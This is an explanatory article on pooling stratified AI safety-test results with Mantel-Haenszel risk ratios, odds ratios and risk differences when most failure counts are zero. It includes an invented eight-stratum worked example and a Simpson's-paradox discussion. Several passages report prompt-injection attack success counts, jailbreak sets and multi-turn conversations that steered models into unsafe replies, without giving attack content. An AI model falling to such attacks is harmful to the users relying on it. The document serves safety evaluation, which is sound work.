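# Comparing the safety failures of two AI systems with Mantel-Haenszel estimators when most counts are zero

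## What is being compared, and how common are zero failures?

The Mantel-Haenszel method compares two groups when the data fall into categories that differ from one another. Nathan Mantel and William Haenszel published it in 1959 for studies of the causes of disease, and medical statisticians later used it to pool clinical trials, including trials with only a handful of rare side effects. The same arithmetic applies to the safety testing of AI systems. An evaluator gives two systems the same kinds of dangerous request, counts how often each behaves unsafely, and wants one figure for the gap between them. Some kinds of request are much harder to handle safely than others, so it makes sense to compare the systems within each kind before combining the results.

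Good systems seldom fail, so in many categories one system has no failures, and often both have none. Most of what statisticians know about these zero counts comes from medicine, but the figures below on how common they are come from AI evaluations.

### Trials, strata and the 2×2 table

A *trial* is one chance for a system to fail, usually one response to one prompt. A *failure* is a trial in which the system did something the evaluation counts as unsafe, such as writing a working phishing email. The arithmetic is the same whether the two systems are different models or one model under two sets of instructions or safeguards.

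The failure rate depends heavily on what counts as a trial. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the safety report for the model Claude Opus 5, describes a test of prompt injection, an attack that hides malicious instructions in material the system reads while it works. An automated attacker made 200 attempts in each of 40 coding scenarios. With extended reasoning switched on, 0.56% of the attempts against Opus 5 succeeded. If each scenario counts as one trial instead, the failure rate is 32.5%, because at least one attempt succeeded in 13 of the 40 scenarios.

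A *stratum* is one category of harm or task in which the evaluator compares the two systems. The results for each stratum go in a *2×2 table*, which lists the number of failures and non-failures for each system.

| | Failures | Non-failures | Trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| System A | *a* | *n* − *a* | *n* |
| System B | *b* | *m* − *b* | *m* |
| Both | *a* + *b* | *N* − *a* − *b* | *N* = *n* + *m* |

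The two systems can have different numbers of trials. In formulas that cover several strata, the subscript *k* identifies the stratum. In stratum *k*, system A has aₖ failures in nₖ trials, system B has bₖ failures in mₖ trials, and the two systems have Nₖ trials in total.

A *cell* is one system's result in one stratum, such as 0 failures in 100 trials. A *single-zero stratum* is one in which exactly one system had no failures, and a *double-zero stratum* is one in which both had none. A *crude comparison* ignores the strata and compares the two systems' overall failure rates, each calculated as total failures divided by total trials.

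### Three measures of the gap

*PresenceBench* (Arroyo Gallego, Ruiz Moreno and colleagues, 2026) provides a small real example for the definitions. It tested whether language models respond better when they receive a description of the user's current state, such as how focused or steady the person is. Safety failures were rare, at 13 in 360 cases. The model failed in 6 of 72 cases when it received the description together with a policy for acting on it (condition A), and in 1 of 72 in the comparison condition (condition B).

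The *risk ratio* is A's failure rate divided by B's, or (*a*/*n*) ÷ (*b*/*m*). Here it is (6/72) ÷ (1/72) = 6, so A failed six times as often as B.

The *odds ratio* makes the same comparison with odds, meaning failures divided by non-failures. A's odds are 6/66 and B's are 1/71, so the odds ratio is about 6.5. In symbols, it is *a*(*m* − *b*) ÷ *b*(*n* − *a*). Conveniently, counting safe responses instead of failures simply inverts the odds ratio, which is not true of the risk ratio. The two ratios differ noticeably when failures are common. For example, 40 failures in 100 trials against 20 in 100 gives a risk ratio of 2 and an odds ratio of 2.67. With 4 in 1,000 against 2 in 1,000, the ratios are 2 and 2.004, a difference too small to matter for most purposes.

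The *risk difference* is A's failure rate minus B's, *a*/*n* − *b*/*m*. In the example it is 5/72, or 6.9 percentage points. Unlike a ratio, it gives the absolute size of the gap. A risk ratio of 2 could mean 40% against 20%, or two failures in a million against one, and which it is matters to someone deciding whether to release a system.

If only A has no failures, both ratios are 0. If only B has none, both are undefined because they require dividing by zero, so swapping the systems' labels can change a ratio from 0 to undefined. Both are also undefined in a double-zero stratum, where each is 0 divided by 0. The risk difference is always defined, and it is 0 in a double-zero stratum.

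Small counts leave the difference between two conditions uncertain even when neither count is zero. For six failures against one, Arroyo Gallego and colleagues give a 95% interval of −0.6 to +15.7 percentage points for the difference in failure rates. If the two conditions had the same failure rate, the probability of a split at least this uneven would be 0.116 by Fisher's exact test. The researchers treat the imbalance as something to follow up, which seems right.

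### How often cells are zero

The most direct figure comes from Broadwater (2026), *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling*, in which 81.7% of prompt–model pairs had no failures in three answers. Broadwater tested four models, ranging from GPT-4o to the small open-weight Gemma 3N, on prompts from AIR-BENCH 2024, a safety benchmark with risk categories based on regulations and company policies. The sample had five prompts from each category at the third level of the benchmark's taxonomy, about 225 in all. Each model answered each prompt three times at temperature 0, the setting at which a model's output varies least.

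These models were not especially safe, with a mean failure rate of 14.4%. Three of the four failed in roughly 7–11% of samples and the fourth in 31.9%, but even the fourth had no failures on about two-thirds of the prompts. Zeros are so common because the failures were concentrated in a few prompts that were unsafe nearly every time, while most prompts were safe every time in this test. If every prompt had failed independently at the average rate, only about 63% of pairs would have had no failures (0.856 cubed), and using each model's own rate raises that to only about 65%. Pairs with at least one failure failed in nearly 80% of their samples on average.

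Each stratum is a category of five prompts, so it shows no failures only if all five are clean. If clean prompts were scattered at random over the categories, about 36% of cells would have no failures (0.817 to the fifth power). Prompts with failures probably cluster in the harder categories and in the weaker model, which would raise that share.

Broadwater repeated the test with 100 samples per prompt at temperature 0, and fewer at higher temperatures. Prompts that had looked safe after three samples often turned out to fail occasionally, and for most prompts the estimated failure rate stabilized only after 20 to 50 samples. Models with similar benchmark scores differed by up to a factor of two in their failure rates. The average of three independent samples is not biased downwards, so Broadwater's conclusion that shallow testing underestimates the risk needs some care. The average is too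 low for most of the intermittent prompts and much too high for the few caught failing. However, three samples cannot distinguish a prompt that never fails from one that fails one time in twenty.

Category results for stronger systems show a similar pattern. The table below shows failure rates for Opus 5 and its predecessor, Opus 4.8, calculated from the harmless-response rates that Anthropic reports for single requests. "API" means the bare model, and "claude.ai" means the consumer product, where standing instructions add some protection.

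| Test | Opus 5, API | Opus 4.8, API | Opus 5, claude.ai | Opus 4.8, claude.ai |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Child safety | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Election integrity | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 0.72% | 0.72% | 0% | 0.05% |
| Disordered eating | 3.11% | 2.30% | 0.33% | 0.30% |
| Overall test, 16 policy areas | 3.66% | 2.54% | 1.46% | 1.21% |

Two of the four categories are double-zero strata on the API. On claude.ai, a third becomes a single-zero stratum, so only disordered eating has failures for both systems. The overall rates are still well above zero. Anthropic attributes the gap between Opus 5 and other recent models on the API mainly to illegal substances and disordered eating.

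Most of these are rates without counts. A child-safety score of 100% could mean 0 failures in 50 trials or 0 in 5,000, and the true failure rate could be much higher in the first case. A third model, Claude Sonnet 5, scored 99.95% on the same test, which would fit one failure in about 2,000 trials or two in about 4,000. The Mantel-Haenszel method requires counts, so a reader cannot apply it to such a table.

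The election results are easier to convert into counts, because Anthropic states that the test has 300 harmful and 300 benign prompts. Claude Fable 5 scored 99.33% on the harmful prompts, which suggests 2 failures in 300, but 4 in 600 would give the same percentage. There can be more trials than prompts, because Opus 5 refused 0.17% of the benign prompts and a single refusal in 300 would be 0.33%. The smallest count that fits is 1 refusal in 600 trials, presumably because Anthropic pools runs with extended reasoning on and off.

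Counts are available for some tests of systems that act on a computer. In one test, attackers tried prompt injection in 129 web-browsing environments. With extended reasoning on and no added safeguards, they succeeded at least once in 11 environments against Opus 5 and in 81 against Opus 4.8. With the strongest safeguards on, those counts fell to 0 for Opus 5 and 1 for Opus 4.8, so a comparison that had shown a clear difference became a single-zero stratum. Comparing Opus 5 with Sonnet 5, which also had 0 of 129, would give a double-zero stratum.

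*Automated Safety Evaluations Across 20 Large Language Models* (Contreras, 2025) scored 20 models from many companies in 10 domains of harm. Twelve models had a perfect score in Misinformation and eight in Malicious Use, so half of the 40 model-domain cells for those two domains have zero failures. But every model had failures in Privacy & Impersonation, where the best score was 45.5%.

Contreras publishes percentages too, but here one can work back to the counts. Each domain began with 25 prompts, and Contreras lists the 24 that were dropped because the automated judge scored them inconsistently, which leaves between 20 and 25 per domain. A score of 95.5% in a domain with 22 prompts can only be one failure. The same reasoning gives the number of zeros for some of the leading models. The median scores of Claude Haiku 3.5, Claude Sonnet 4, Nova Premier and GPT 4.1 Nano are possible only if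 each had exactly five domains without a failure. Since three of the ten domains had no perfect scores from anyone, those five must lie among the other seven, and any two of the four models therefore share at least three double-zero strata. Contreras ran the tests in May and June 2025, on prompts written to provoke failures. (The counts also depend on the judge, and in cells this small one wrong label can make or remove a zero.)

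Evaluators can reduce the number of zeros by making the tests harder. Opus 5 had no failures on single child-safety requests through the API, but it behaved inappropriately in 14% of longer conversations on the subject, in which a simulated user tried to steer it step by step. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports results on deliberately difficult conversations. The company introduced them because its earlier tests for the same categories had become "relatively saturated", with nearly every model scoring close to the maximum.

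However, the harder prompts put older models at a disadvantage, because OpenAI built these tests around cases that its existing models were handling badly. OpenAI acknowledges something similar for its fixed set of jailbreaks (prompts designed to get past a model's refusals), where it expected older models to score lower. It also warns that error rates on the difficult conversations do not represent ordinary use. An evaluator may therefore have to choose between a standard test with many zeros and a selected one that favours the newer model.

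Releasing the individual responses is the best remedy for missing counts. The record of Stanford AIMS Lab's *SimpleSafetyTests*, a set of 100 blunt requests about severe harms, includes the response data for each item from 81 models. Anyone can rebuild the 2×2 tables after deciding which of the intermediate scores that the judge sometimes gave count as failures. The lab also marks this test as saturated, so many of the rebuilt cells will presumably be zeros.

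### An invented example with eight strata

The invented data set below is the worked example from here on. The numbers of trials are deliberately uneven, with system A having six times as many as system B in stratum 1 and fewer than B in every other stratum. This might happen if two teams tested their systems separately and one concentrated on the category it worried about most.

| Stratum | System A | System B | Trials (*N*) | Risk ratio | Risk difference (points) |
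|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12/600 | 3/100 | 700 | 0.67 | −1.00 |
| 2 | 1/200 | 4/400 | 600 | 0.50 | −0.50 |
| 3 | 0/100 | 1/300 | 400 | 0 | −0.33 |
| 4 | 0/100 | 0/240 | 340 | no value | 0 |
| 5 | 0/100 | 0/240 | 340 | no value | 0 |
| 6 | 0/100 | 0/240 | 340 | no value | 0 |
| 7 | 0/100 | 0/240 | 340 | no value | 0 |
| 8 | 0/100 | 0/240 | 340 | no value | 0 |

Eleven of the sixteen cells are zero. This table is sparser than the 2025 matrix, in which four of the leading models had zeros in half of their domains, and is probably closer to what a strong 2026 system produces on a standard test. Stratum 3 is the only single-zero stratum, and strata 4 to 8 are double-zero. System A has the lower failure rate in all three strata with any failures, but in stratum 3 the difference comes from a single failure by system B.

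## How does the Mantel-Haenszel method combine the strata?

The Mantel-Haenszel method adds across the strata first, then divides once. Averaging the strata's risk ratios would be a poor summary of the invented data set, because only three of its eight strata have a risk ratio, and one of the three is 0. The method's formulas and their proofs come from medical statistics.

### Where the method came from

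William Haenszel had studied smoking and lung cancer for years. According to Gail (1999), in *Some of Nathan Mantel's Contributions to Epidemiology*, Haenszel invited Mantel to help him write about how to analyse such studies. These studies start with people with lung cancer and people without it, and compare how many in each group smoked. Age can distort the comparison because it is related to both smoking and the risk of cancer.

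Researchers already made the comparison separately within age groups, but they had no simple, reliable way to combine the results. In 1954, William Cochran published a test that did this for a few large groups. Mantel and Haenszel's *Statistical Aspects of the Analysis of Data From Retrospective Studies of Disease* (1959) gave a nearly identical test that also works for small groups, and added an estimate of the size of the difference.

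Mantel and Haenszel's worked example compared women with and without certain lung cancers, in twelve strata defined by age and occupation. The pooled odds ratio for smoking more than a pack a day, against never smoking, was 10.7. Ignoring the strata gave 7.1. Two of the twelve strata in this first published example contained no women, ill or healthy, who smoked more than a pack a day.

The 1959 paper pools only odds ratios, because a study that selects people by whether they are ill cannot measure how often people fall ill. StatsDirect's software manual, *Relative Risk (Risk Ratio) Meta-analysis*, credits the risk-ratio version to Rothman and Boice. *Clarifying the Role of the Mantel-Haenszel Risk Difference Estimator in Randomized Clinical Trials* (Qiu, Qian and colleagues, 2024) credits the risk-difference version to Greenland and Robins in 1985. A safety evaluator sets the number of trials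 and counts the failures, and so can use all three measures.

### The three estimators and their weights

In the table, Σ means the sum over all strata.

| Measure | Pooled estimate | Weight of one stratum |
|---|---|---|
| Risk ratio | Σ(*am*/*N*) ÷ Σ(*bn*/*N*) | *bn*/*N* |
| Odds ratio | Σ(*a*(*m* − *b*)/*N*) ÷ Σ(*b*(*n* − *a*)/*N*) | *b*(*n* − *a*)/*N* |
| Risk difference | Σ((*am* − *bn*)/*N*) ÷ Σ(*nm*/*N*) | *nm*/*N* |

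In the risk ratio, the term *am*/*N* is A's failures multiplied by B's share of the trials in the stratum, and *bn*/*N* is B's failures multiplied by A's share. In stratum 1, system A ran six of every seven trials, so its 12 failures count as 12 × 1/7, or 1.71, and B's 3 failures count as 3 × 6/7, or 2.57. This scaling corrects for one system having run more trials than the other. If A's true failure rate in a stratum is half of B's, the expected value of *am*/*N* is exactly half that of *bn*/*N*, however few trials there are. If the true ratio is one half in every stratum, the expected sum of the *am*/*N* terms is also half that of the *bn*/*N* terms.

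Each estimate is also a weighted average of the results in the separate strata. *Statistical algorithms in Review Manager 5* (Deeks and Higgins, 2010) presents all three this way for a program that pools medical studies. For the risk ratio, the result in one stratum is *am*/(*bn*) and its weight is *bn*/*N*. Their product is *am*/*N*, so dividing the sum of these products by the total weight gives the formula in the table.

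The risk difference has the simplest weight, *nm*/*N*, which depends only on the numbers of trials. It is larger for strata with more trials and for strata where the two systems have similar numbers of trials. Stratum 1 has more trials than stratum 2 (700 versus 600) but a smaller weight (85.7 versus 133.3). If its 700 trials were split evenly between the systems, its weight would be 175. The weight is always smaller than the smaller of the two trial counts, so with 100 trials of B, stratum 1 would have a weight below 100 however many trials of A an evaluator ran.

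Mantel and Haenszel used the same quantity to plan studies. They advised keeping the ratio between the two groups constant across strata, which for an AI evaluation would mean giving A the same share of the trials in every category. They also noted that a stratum in which one group is empty gets no weight, so a category that only one of two laboratories tested drops out of the comparison.

The risk-ratio weight *bn*/*N* equals *nm*/*N* multiplied by B's failure rate, so it also gives more weight to strata where B fails often. When failures are rare, the odds-ratio weight is almost the same. Mantel and Haenszel thought these weights roughly matched the precision of each stratum's result and could also be defended as a measure of importance, since doubling a large risk matters more than doubling a small one. The argument about importance is weaker for safety testing because the weights don't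 reflect how bad a failure is, so a category with rare but catastrophic failures has little influence on the pooled ratio.

### The data set, line by line

| Stratum | A's scaled failures (*am*/*N*) | B's scaled failures (*bn*/*N*) | Share of total weight | Risk ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 × 100/700 = 1.714 | 3 × 600/700 = 2.571 | 61.9% | 0.67 |
| 2 | 1 × 400/600 = 0.667 | 4 × 200/600 = 1.333 | 32.1% | 0.50 |
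| 3 | 0 × 300/400 = 0 | 1 × 100/400 = 0.250 | 6.0% | 0 |
| 4 to 8 | 0 | 0 | 0% | no value |
| Sum | 2.381 | 4.155 | 100% | |

The pooled risk ratio is 2.381 ÷ 4.155 = 0.573, so A's failure rate is about 57% of B's when the systems are compared category by category. The crude ratio is 2.32, which puts A's failure rate above B's. Stratum 1 has most of the weight despite its very uneven trial numbers, because B failed in 3% of its trials there, compared with 1% in stratum 2.

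For the odds ratio, the terms on A's side are 1.663, 0.660 and 0, and sum to 2.323. Those on B's side are 2.520, 1.327 and 0.250, and sum to 4.097. The pooled odds ratio is 2.323 / 4.097 = 0.567, which is very close to the risk ratio because failures are rare in every stratum.

The top sum minus the bottom sum is −1.774 for both ratios. The two results are always equal because *a*(*m* − *b*) − *b*(*n* − *a*) simplifies to *am* − *bn*. This value is also the numerator of the risk difference. The three estimators therefore always agree about which system did better overall, though the size of the risk difference also depends on strata 4 to 8, which don't affect the two ratios.

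### Zeros and inverse-variance pooling

Most methods for pooling medical studies work in two stages, as the handbook of Cochrane, an organization that reviews medical evidence, describes. The analyst first calculates a result for each study and then takes a weighted average of those results. The standard version is *inverse-variance pooling*. For a risk ratio, the analyst takes the logarithm of the ratio in each stratum, weights it by 1 divided by its variance, averages, and converts back. The estimated variance of the log risk ratio in one stratum is

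1/*a* − 1/*n* + 1/*b* − 1/*m*.

If *a* or *b* is zero, the logarithm is undefined and the variance formula divides by zero. The analyst must then drop the stratum or alter its counts, usually by adding 0.5 to each.

In the worked example, inverse-variance pooling without any alteration can use only strata 1 and 2, and it gives a risk ratio of 0.62. Now suppose that A had not failed its one trial in stratum 2. That is better performance by A, and the Mantel-Haenszel ratio falls from 0.57 to 0.41. But stratum 2 has become a single-zero stratum, so inverse-variance pooling loses it and is left with the 0.67 from stratum 1. Its estimate has moved in B's favour because A failed less often. (The drop from 0.57 to 0.41 is also a warning about how much a single failure can matter.)

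Zero counts don't cause this problem in the Mantel-Haenszel sums, because a zero count just adds a zero to one of them. Dividing B's rate by A's instead shows why the order of operations matters. The ratio for stratum 3 is then undefined and its weight is 0, so the estimate can't be calculated as a weighted average. It can still be calculated as a ratio of sums, 4.155 ÷ 2.381 = 1.745, which is exactly 1 ÷ 0.573 and includes B's failure in stratum 3.

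*An easy approach to the Robins-Breslow-Greenland variance estimator* (Silcocks, 2005) states that zeros affect the Mantel-Haenszel weights only by deleting strata. That is correct for the weights, but a single-zero stratum with no weight can still add failures to the other sum in the ratio. Only a double-zero stratum drops out of the ratios completely.

If B has no failures in any stratum, both pooled ratios are undefined. If A has none, the ratios are 0 and the usual interval does not exist. When each system has at least one failure across the strata, the ratios can be calculated without changing the counts, as Efthimiou (2019) points out in guidance on pooling rare events in medicine. In *Performance of several types of beta-binomial models in comparison to standard approaches*, Felsch, Beckmann and colleagues (2022) simulated medical studies and left the counts unchanged for the Mantel-Haenszel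 odds ratio, but added 0.5 in single-zero studies for the inverse-variance methods.

Software labels can be misleading. *The 'Random-Effects Mantel-Haenszel Method' in Cochrane Reviews*, a page from the makers of metafor, a package for pooling studies, warns that the method in its title is really a standard random-effects model, which allows the true effect to vary between studies. The formulas in Deeks and Higgins confirm this for Review Manager 5. That option weights each study by the inverse of a variance, so the problem with zeros returns.

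### How uncertain the pooled ratio is

Greenland and Robins supplied the usual variance for the logarithm of the pooled risk ratio in 1985. SAS's *Cochran-Mantel-Haenszel Statistics*, the manual page of a widely used statistics package, gives it in a form equivalent to

Σ[(*nm*(*a* + *b*) − *abN*)/*N*²] ÷ [Σ(*am*/*N*) × Σ(*bn*/*N*)].

The variance formula also sums over the strata before dividing, so a zero in one stratum does not make the variance undefined. In the example, strata 1 to 3 contribute 1.785, 1.104 and 0.188 to the numerator, for a total of 3.077, and the double-zero strata contribute nothing. The denominator is 2.381 × 4.155 = 9.892. The variance is therefore 0.311, and its square root, the standard error, is 0.558.

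The logarithm of 0.573 is −0.557. Adding and subtracting 1.96 standard errors gives a range from −1.650 to 0.536, and converting back gives a 95% interval of 0.19 to 1.71. The data are compatible with A failing at about a fifth of B's rate or about 70% more often than B. The interval is wide because the 3,400 trials produced only 21 failures.

For the odds ratio, the standard choice is the Robins-Breslow-Greenland variance, published in 1986. Silcocks shows informally where it comes from. The starting point is the familiar variance of a single log odds ratio, the sum of 1 over each of the four counts, which fails if any count is zero. Substituting the pooled odds ratio for the separate ones removes the division by individual counts. This can be done in two ways, depending on which row of the table comes first, and the final formula is the average of the two. Write *R* = *a*(*m* − *b*)/*N*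 and *S* = *b*(*n* − *a*)/*N* for the terms of the odds ratio, and *P* = (*a* + *m* − *b*)/*N* and *Q* = (*b* + *n* − *a*)/*N*. The variance of the log odds ratio is then

Σ*PR*/(2(Σ*R*)²) + Σ(*PS* + *QR*)/(2Σ*R*Σ*S*) + Σ*QS*/(2(Σ*S*)²).

It comes to 0.305 here, for a 95% interval of 0.19 to 1.67.

These variances are approximations that improve as the data grow. Qiu and colleagues define two ways stratified data can grow. In the setting with few large strata, the number of strata is fixed and the number of trials in each keeps increasing, as when an evaluator runs more prompts in the same eight categories. In the setting with many small strata, the number of strata increases and none exceeds a fixed size, as when an evaluator adds prompts and treats each one as its own stratum, with a few answers from each system.

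The Greenland-Robins variance for the risk ratio and the Robins-Breslow-Greenland variance for the odds ratio hold in both settings. Silcocks checks the extreme case of many small strata, in which each system answers each prompt once. The pooled odds ratio is then the number of prompts that only A failed divided by the number that only B failed. The variance of its logarithm reduces to 1 over the first number plus 1 over the second, which is the standard result for matched pairs.

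Breslow (1981), in *Odds Ratio Estimators When the Data Are Sparse*, proved that as the number of small tables grows, inverse-variance pooling converges to a wrong value for the odds ratio, while the Mantel-Haenszel estimate converges to the true one. Greenland and Robins (1985), in *Estimation of a Common Effect Parameter from Sparse Follow-up Data*, found the same contrast for the risk ratio and risk difference. A log ratio calculated from a small table is biased, and averaging over thousands of tables does not remove the bias. The Mantel-Haenszel method sums across tables before dividing, so the noise averages out first.

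The risk difference needs more care. Its Greenland-Robins variance is

Σ[(*nm*/*N*)² × (*a*(*n* − *a*)/*n*³ + *b*(*m* − *b*)/*m*³)] ÷ [Σ(*nm*/*N*)]².

A cell with no failures adds nothing to the formula's numerator, as if 0 failures in 100 trials proved that the failure rate was exactly zero. Qiu and colleagues report that this formula is valid only when the strata are few and large. A later formula by Sato is also valid for many small strata if the true difference is the same in all of them, and Qiu and colleagues propose a third that does not require this condition.

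It is less clear how much the variance formulas for the ratios depend on the true ratio being the same in every stratum. Vanderbeek, Ross and colleagues (2022), in *Prognostic Covariate Adjustment for Binary Outcomes Using Stratification*, state that the formula for the risk ratio is valid even if the true ratio differs between strata. They work with randomized trials, where each treatment has about the same share of patients in every stratum, and the claim is then approximately right for rare failures. It is harder to rely on when the shares are as uneven as in the worked example, because the formula assumes a common ratio to simplify each stratum's contribution.

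Both settings also differ from a safety evaluation full of zeros. Qiu and colleagues' proofs require failure rates to stay above a fixed minimum, so both systems would fail many times in a large enough stratum. A stratum with 0 failures in 240 trials has many trials but gives almost no information about the ratio. Greenland and Robins's results for Poisson models, which treat failures as counts of rare events, are probably a closer match because they allow each stratum to have very few failures. But they still rely on the number of strata becoming large, and only three strata in the worked example have any failures.

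### The Cochran-Mantel-Haenszel test

An evaluator can also test whether the data are compatible with no difference between the systems in any stratum. This is usually called the Cochran-Mantel-Haenszel test, although *Assessing covariate-adjusted risk differences in small-sample clinical trials* (2026) notes that "Mantel-Haenszel test" would be more accurate. Cochran's version divides by *N* in the variance where the later version divides by *N* − 1. This hardly matters in a stratum of 700 trials, but in a stratum of two trials it makes Cochran's variance half as large as the later one.

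The test takes the total number of failures in each stratum as given. If the systems are equally safe, A should have a share of those failures equal to its share of the trials, so its expected number is *n*(*a* + *b*)/*N*. The actual number will vary around this by chance, in the same way as the number of marked cards in a hand of *n* dealt from a pack of *N*. Its variance is

*nm*(*a* + *b*)(*N* − *a* − *b*) ÷ (*N*²(*N* − 1)).

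| Stratum | A's failures, observed | Expected | Observed − expected | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 12.857 | −0.857 | 1.800 |
| 2 | 1 | 1.667 | −0.667 | 1.104 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.250 | −0.250 | 0.188 |
| 4 to 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Sum | 13 | 14.774 | −1.774 | 3.091 |

The test statistic is the square of the summed difference divided by the summed variance, or 1.774² ÷ 3.091 = 1.02. Comparing it with a chi-square distribution with one degree of freedom gives a p-value of 0.31. Mantel and Haenszel subtracted half a unit from the size of the difference before squaring, because failures come in whole numbers and the chi-square curve is smooth. That lowers the statistic to 0.52 and raises the p-value to 0.47. (This half has nothing to do with the 0.5 that some methods add to the counts.)

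The correction makes the test more accurate here. If the systems were equally safe and the stratum totals stayed the same, the exact probability that A would have 13 or fewer of the 21 failures would be 0.228. The corrected test gives 0.234 and the uncorrected one gives 0.157. To decide whether to trust the approximation, SAS uses Mantel and Fleiss's rule that A's expected total must be at least 5 away from both the lowest and the highest total A could have had. A's expected total is 14.77 and the possible range is 0 to 21, so the smaller distance is 6.23 and the example passes, though it would not with just a few fewer failures.

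The summed difference of −1.774 links the three estimators. Glimm (2026) shows in *The Cochran–Mantel–Haenszel test as a test of the average treatment effect* that observed minus expected failures, added over the strata, equals the sum of the risk differences with weights *nm*/*N*. The test and the estimates therefore always agree on the direction of the difference, and the statistic without the half-unit correction is zero exactly when the pooled ratios are 1.

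The test is valid even when the ratio varies between strata, but its power depends on the gaps mostly having the same sign. If A has ten more failures than expected in one category and ten fewer in another, the two gaps cancel and the statistic is zero. SAS gives the same caution. Mantel and Haenszel, who thought a constant ratio "usually untenable", advised readers to look at the separate strata as well, especially the larger ones.

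## When does the pooled result differ from a comparison of total failure rates?

In the invented data set, the pooled risk ratio of 0.57 favors system A, but the total failure rates favor system B. A failed in 13 of 1,400 trials (0.93%) and B in 8 of 2,000 (0.40%), which gives a crude risk ratio of 2.32, even though A has the lower failure rate in every stratum with any failures. The risk difference also changes sign, from −0.27 percentage points when pooled to +0.53 when crude.

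The 95% interval for the crude ratio is 0.97 to 5.6, which overlaps the pooled interval of 0.19 to 1.71. Neither comparison is convincing evidence that the systems differ. But more data of the same kind would not resolve the disagreement between the two ratios, because multiplying every count by 100 would narrow both intervals without changing either ratio.

### Why the totals favour system B

The two systems ran different mixes of trials. A ran 43% of its trials in stratum 1, where both systems fail most often, and B ran only 5% of its trials there. To separate the effect of the mix from the difference between the systems, one can work out how many failures B would have had on A's mix. At B's observed rates, A's 1,400 trials would have produced 600 × 3% + 200 × 1% + 100 × 0.33% = 20.3 failures, a rate of 1.45%. The crude ratio is then the product of two ratios:

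2.32 = (13 ÷ 20.3) × (1.45% ÷ 0.40%) = 0.64 × 3.63.

The 0.64 compares the two systems on the same mix. It differs slightly from 0.57 because it weights the strata by A's trials. The 3.63 compares B with itself on two different mixes, so it contains no information about A's safety.

Statisticians call this calculation indirect standardization, and it is much older than the Mantel-Haenszel method. Keiding and Clayton (2014), in *Standardization and Control for Confounding in Observational Studies*, reproduce an example that the Danish economist H. Westergaard published in 1882. Between 1815 and 1870, 341 Danish doctors died. At the death rates of Danish men of the same ages there should have been 301 deaths, so medicine looked like an unhealthy profession. Westergaard then used separate death rates for Copenhagen, the provincial towns and the countryside. The expected number rose to 392, and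 doctors looked healthier than average. Most of them lived in Copenhagen and the towns, where death rates were higher. (Rural doctors still did worse than their neighbours, with 74 deaths against 53 expected.)

This kind of reversal is an instance of Simpson's paradox. *Simpson's Paradox* (2021) gives a strict definition for two tables, in which one group has the higher rate in both tables but the lower rate in their sum. Strata 1 and 2 meet this definition on their own, since A's combined rate there is 13/800 and B's is 7/500, a ratio of 1.16. Adding stratum 3 raises the ratio to 1.44, and adding the five double-zero strata raises it to 2.32. Those five contain no failures, but B had 1,200 trials in them and A had 500, so they lower B's overall rate more than A's. An evaluator can therefore lower any system's crude failure rate by running more of the tests that it always passes.

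The paradox also occurs in real data on rare side effects, at rates similar to those of a fairly safe AI system. Rücker and Schumacher (2008) examined 42 trials of the diabetes drug rosiglitazone in *Simpson's paradox visualized*. Heart attacks occurred in 86 of 15,556 patients on the drug (0.55%) and 72 of 12,277 in the comparison groups (0.59%), for a crude odds ratio of 0.94. Several versions of the Mantel-Haenszel method gave odds ratios between 1.26 and 1.36, although most of these results were not statistically significant. Many trials had far more patients on the drug than off it, partly because the original analysts had merged several groups that took it. These trials also tended to have few heart attacks, and many were short.

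The usual measures of whether an effect varies between trials did not detect the problem, because they are based on the drug's effect and the imbalance was in the group sizes. An evaluator should therefore check the trial counts for this imbalance before looking at any results.

Rücker and Schumacher also checked 157 other sets of medical studies. The sign of the risk difference changed in nine of them (5.7%), and in all nine the effect was far from significant. Full reversals seem to be uncommon in medicine, where most trials have groups of similar size. This may not hold for safety evaluations in which nobody tried to balance the trials.

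The totals can also mislead without reversing the result. Altman and Deeks (2002), in *Meta-analysis, Simpson's paradox, and the number needed to treat*, examined two trials of nicotine gum with unbalanced groups. Each trial found that gum raised the share of people who quit smoking by 6 percentage points, but adding up the totals gave 3 points. Across all 51 trials of the gum, the totals instead overstated the effect, giving 8.1 points compared with 6.1 from the Mantel-Haenszel method. Altman and Deeks add that using totals tends to produce narrower confidence intervals. The misleading crude comparison also looks more precise in the invented data set, where the standard error of its log risk ratio is 0.448, compared with 0.558 for the pooled one.

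### When the two comparisons must agree

The mix has no effect if B's failure rate is the same in every stratum. Felsch and colleagues point out that adding up tables relies on this assumption, which rarely holds in medicine. The assumption is no more reliable for AI systems, whose failures tend to concentrate in a few categories.

The mix also has no effect if the ratio of A's trials to B's is the same in every stratum, and this is something the evaluator controls. Suppose A has *c* times as many trials as B in each stratum, so that *n* = *cm* and *N* = (1 + *c*)*m*. B's share of the trials, *m*/*N*, is then 1/(1 + *c*) everywhere, and A's share is *c*/(1 + *c*). These constants come out of the sums:

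Σ(*am*/*N*) ÷ Σ(*bn*/*N*) = [Σ*a*/(1 + *c*)] ÷ [*c*Σ*b*/(1 + *c*)] = Σ*a* ÷ (*c*Σ*b*).

Since A's total number of trials is *c* times B's, the last expression is the crude risk ratio. For the risk difference, the weight *nm*/*N* becomes *n*/(1 + *c*), and the pooled estimate is

(Σ*a* − *c*Σ*b*) ÷ Σ*n* = Σ*a*/Σ*n* − Σ*b*/Σ*m*,

which is the crude risk difference. The derivation makes no assumption about the failure rates, and it holds however many cells are zero. It also holds however the evaluator draws the strata, as long as the ratio of trials stays constant.

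If the smaller trial count in each stratum of the example were raised to match the larger one, with the observed failure rates unchanged, A would have 14 failures in 2,500 trials and B would have 23 in 2,500. The risk ratio would then be 0.61 whether one pools the strata or divides 14 by 23.

The most common case in which the pooled point estimate matches the one from the totals is a fixed set of prompts that both systems answer the same number of times. In Anthropic's browser test, for instance, sorting the 129 environments by type of website could not change the risk ratio of 11/81 between Opus 5 and Opus 4.8. The Mantel-Haenszel method also makes little difference to the usual interval when failures are rare, and in the balanced example it reduces the standard error by less than 1%.

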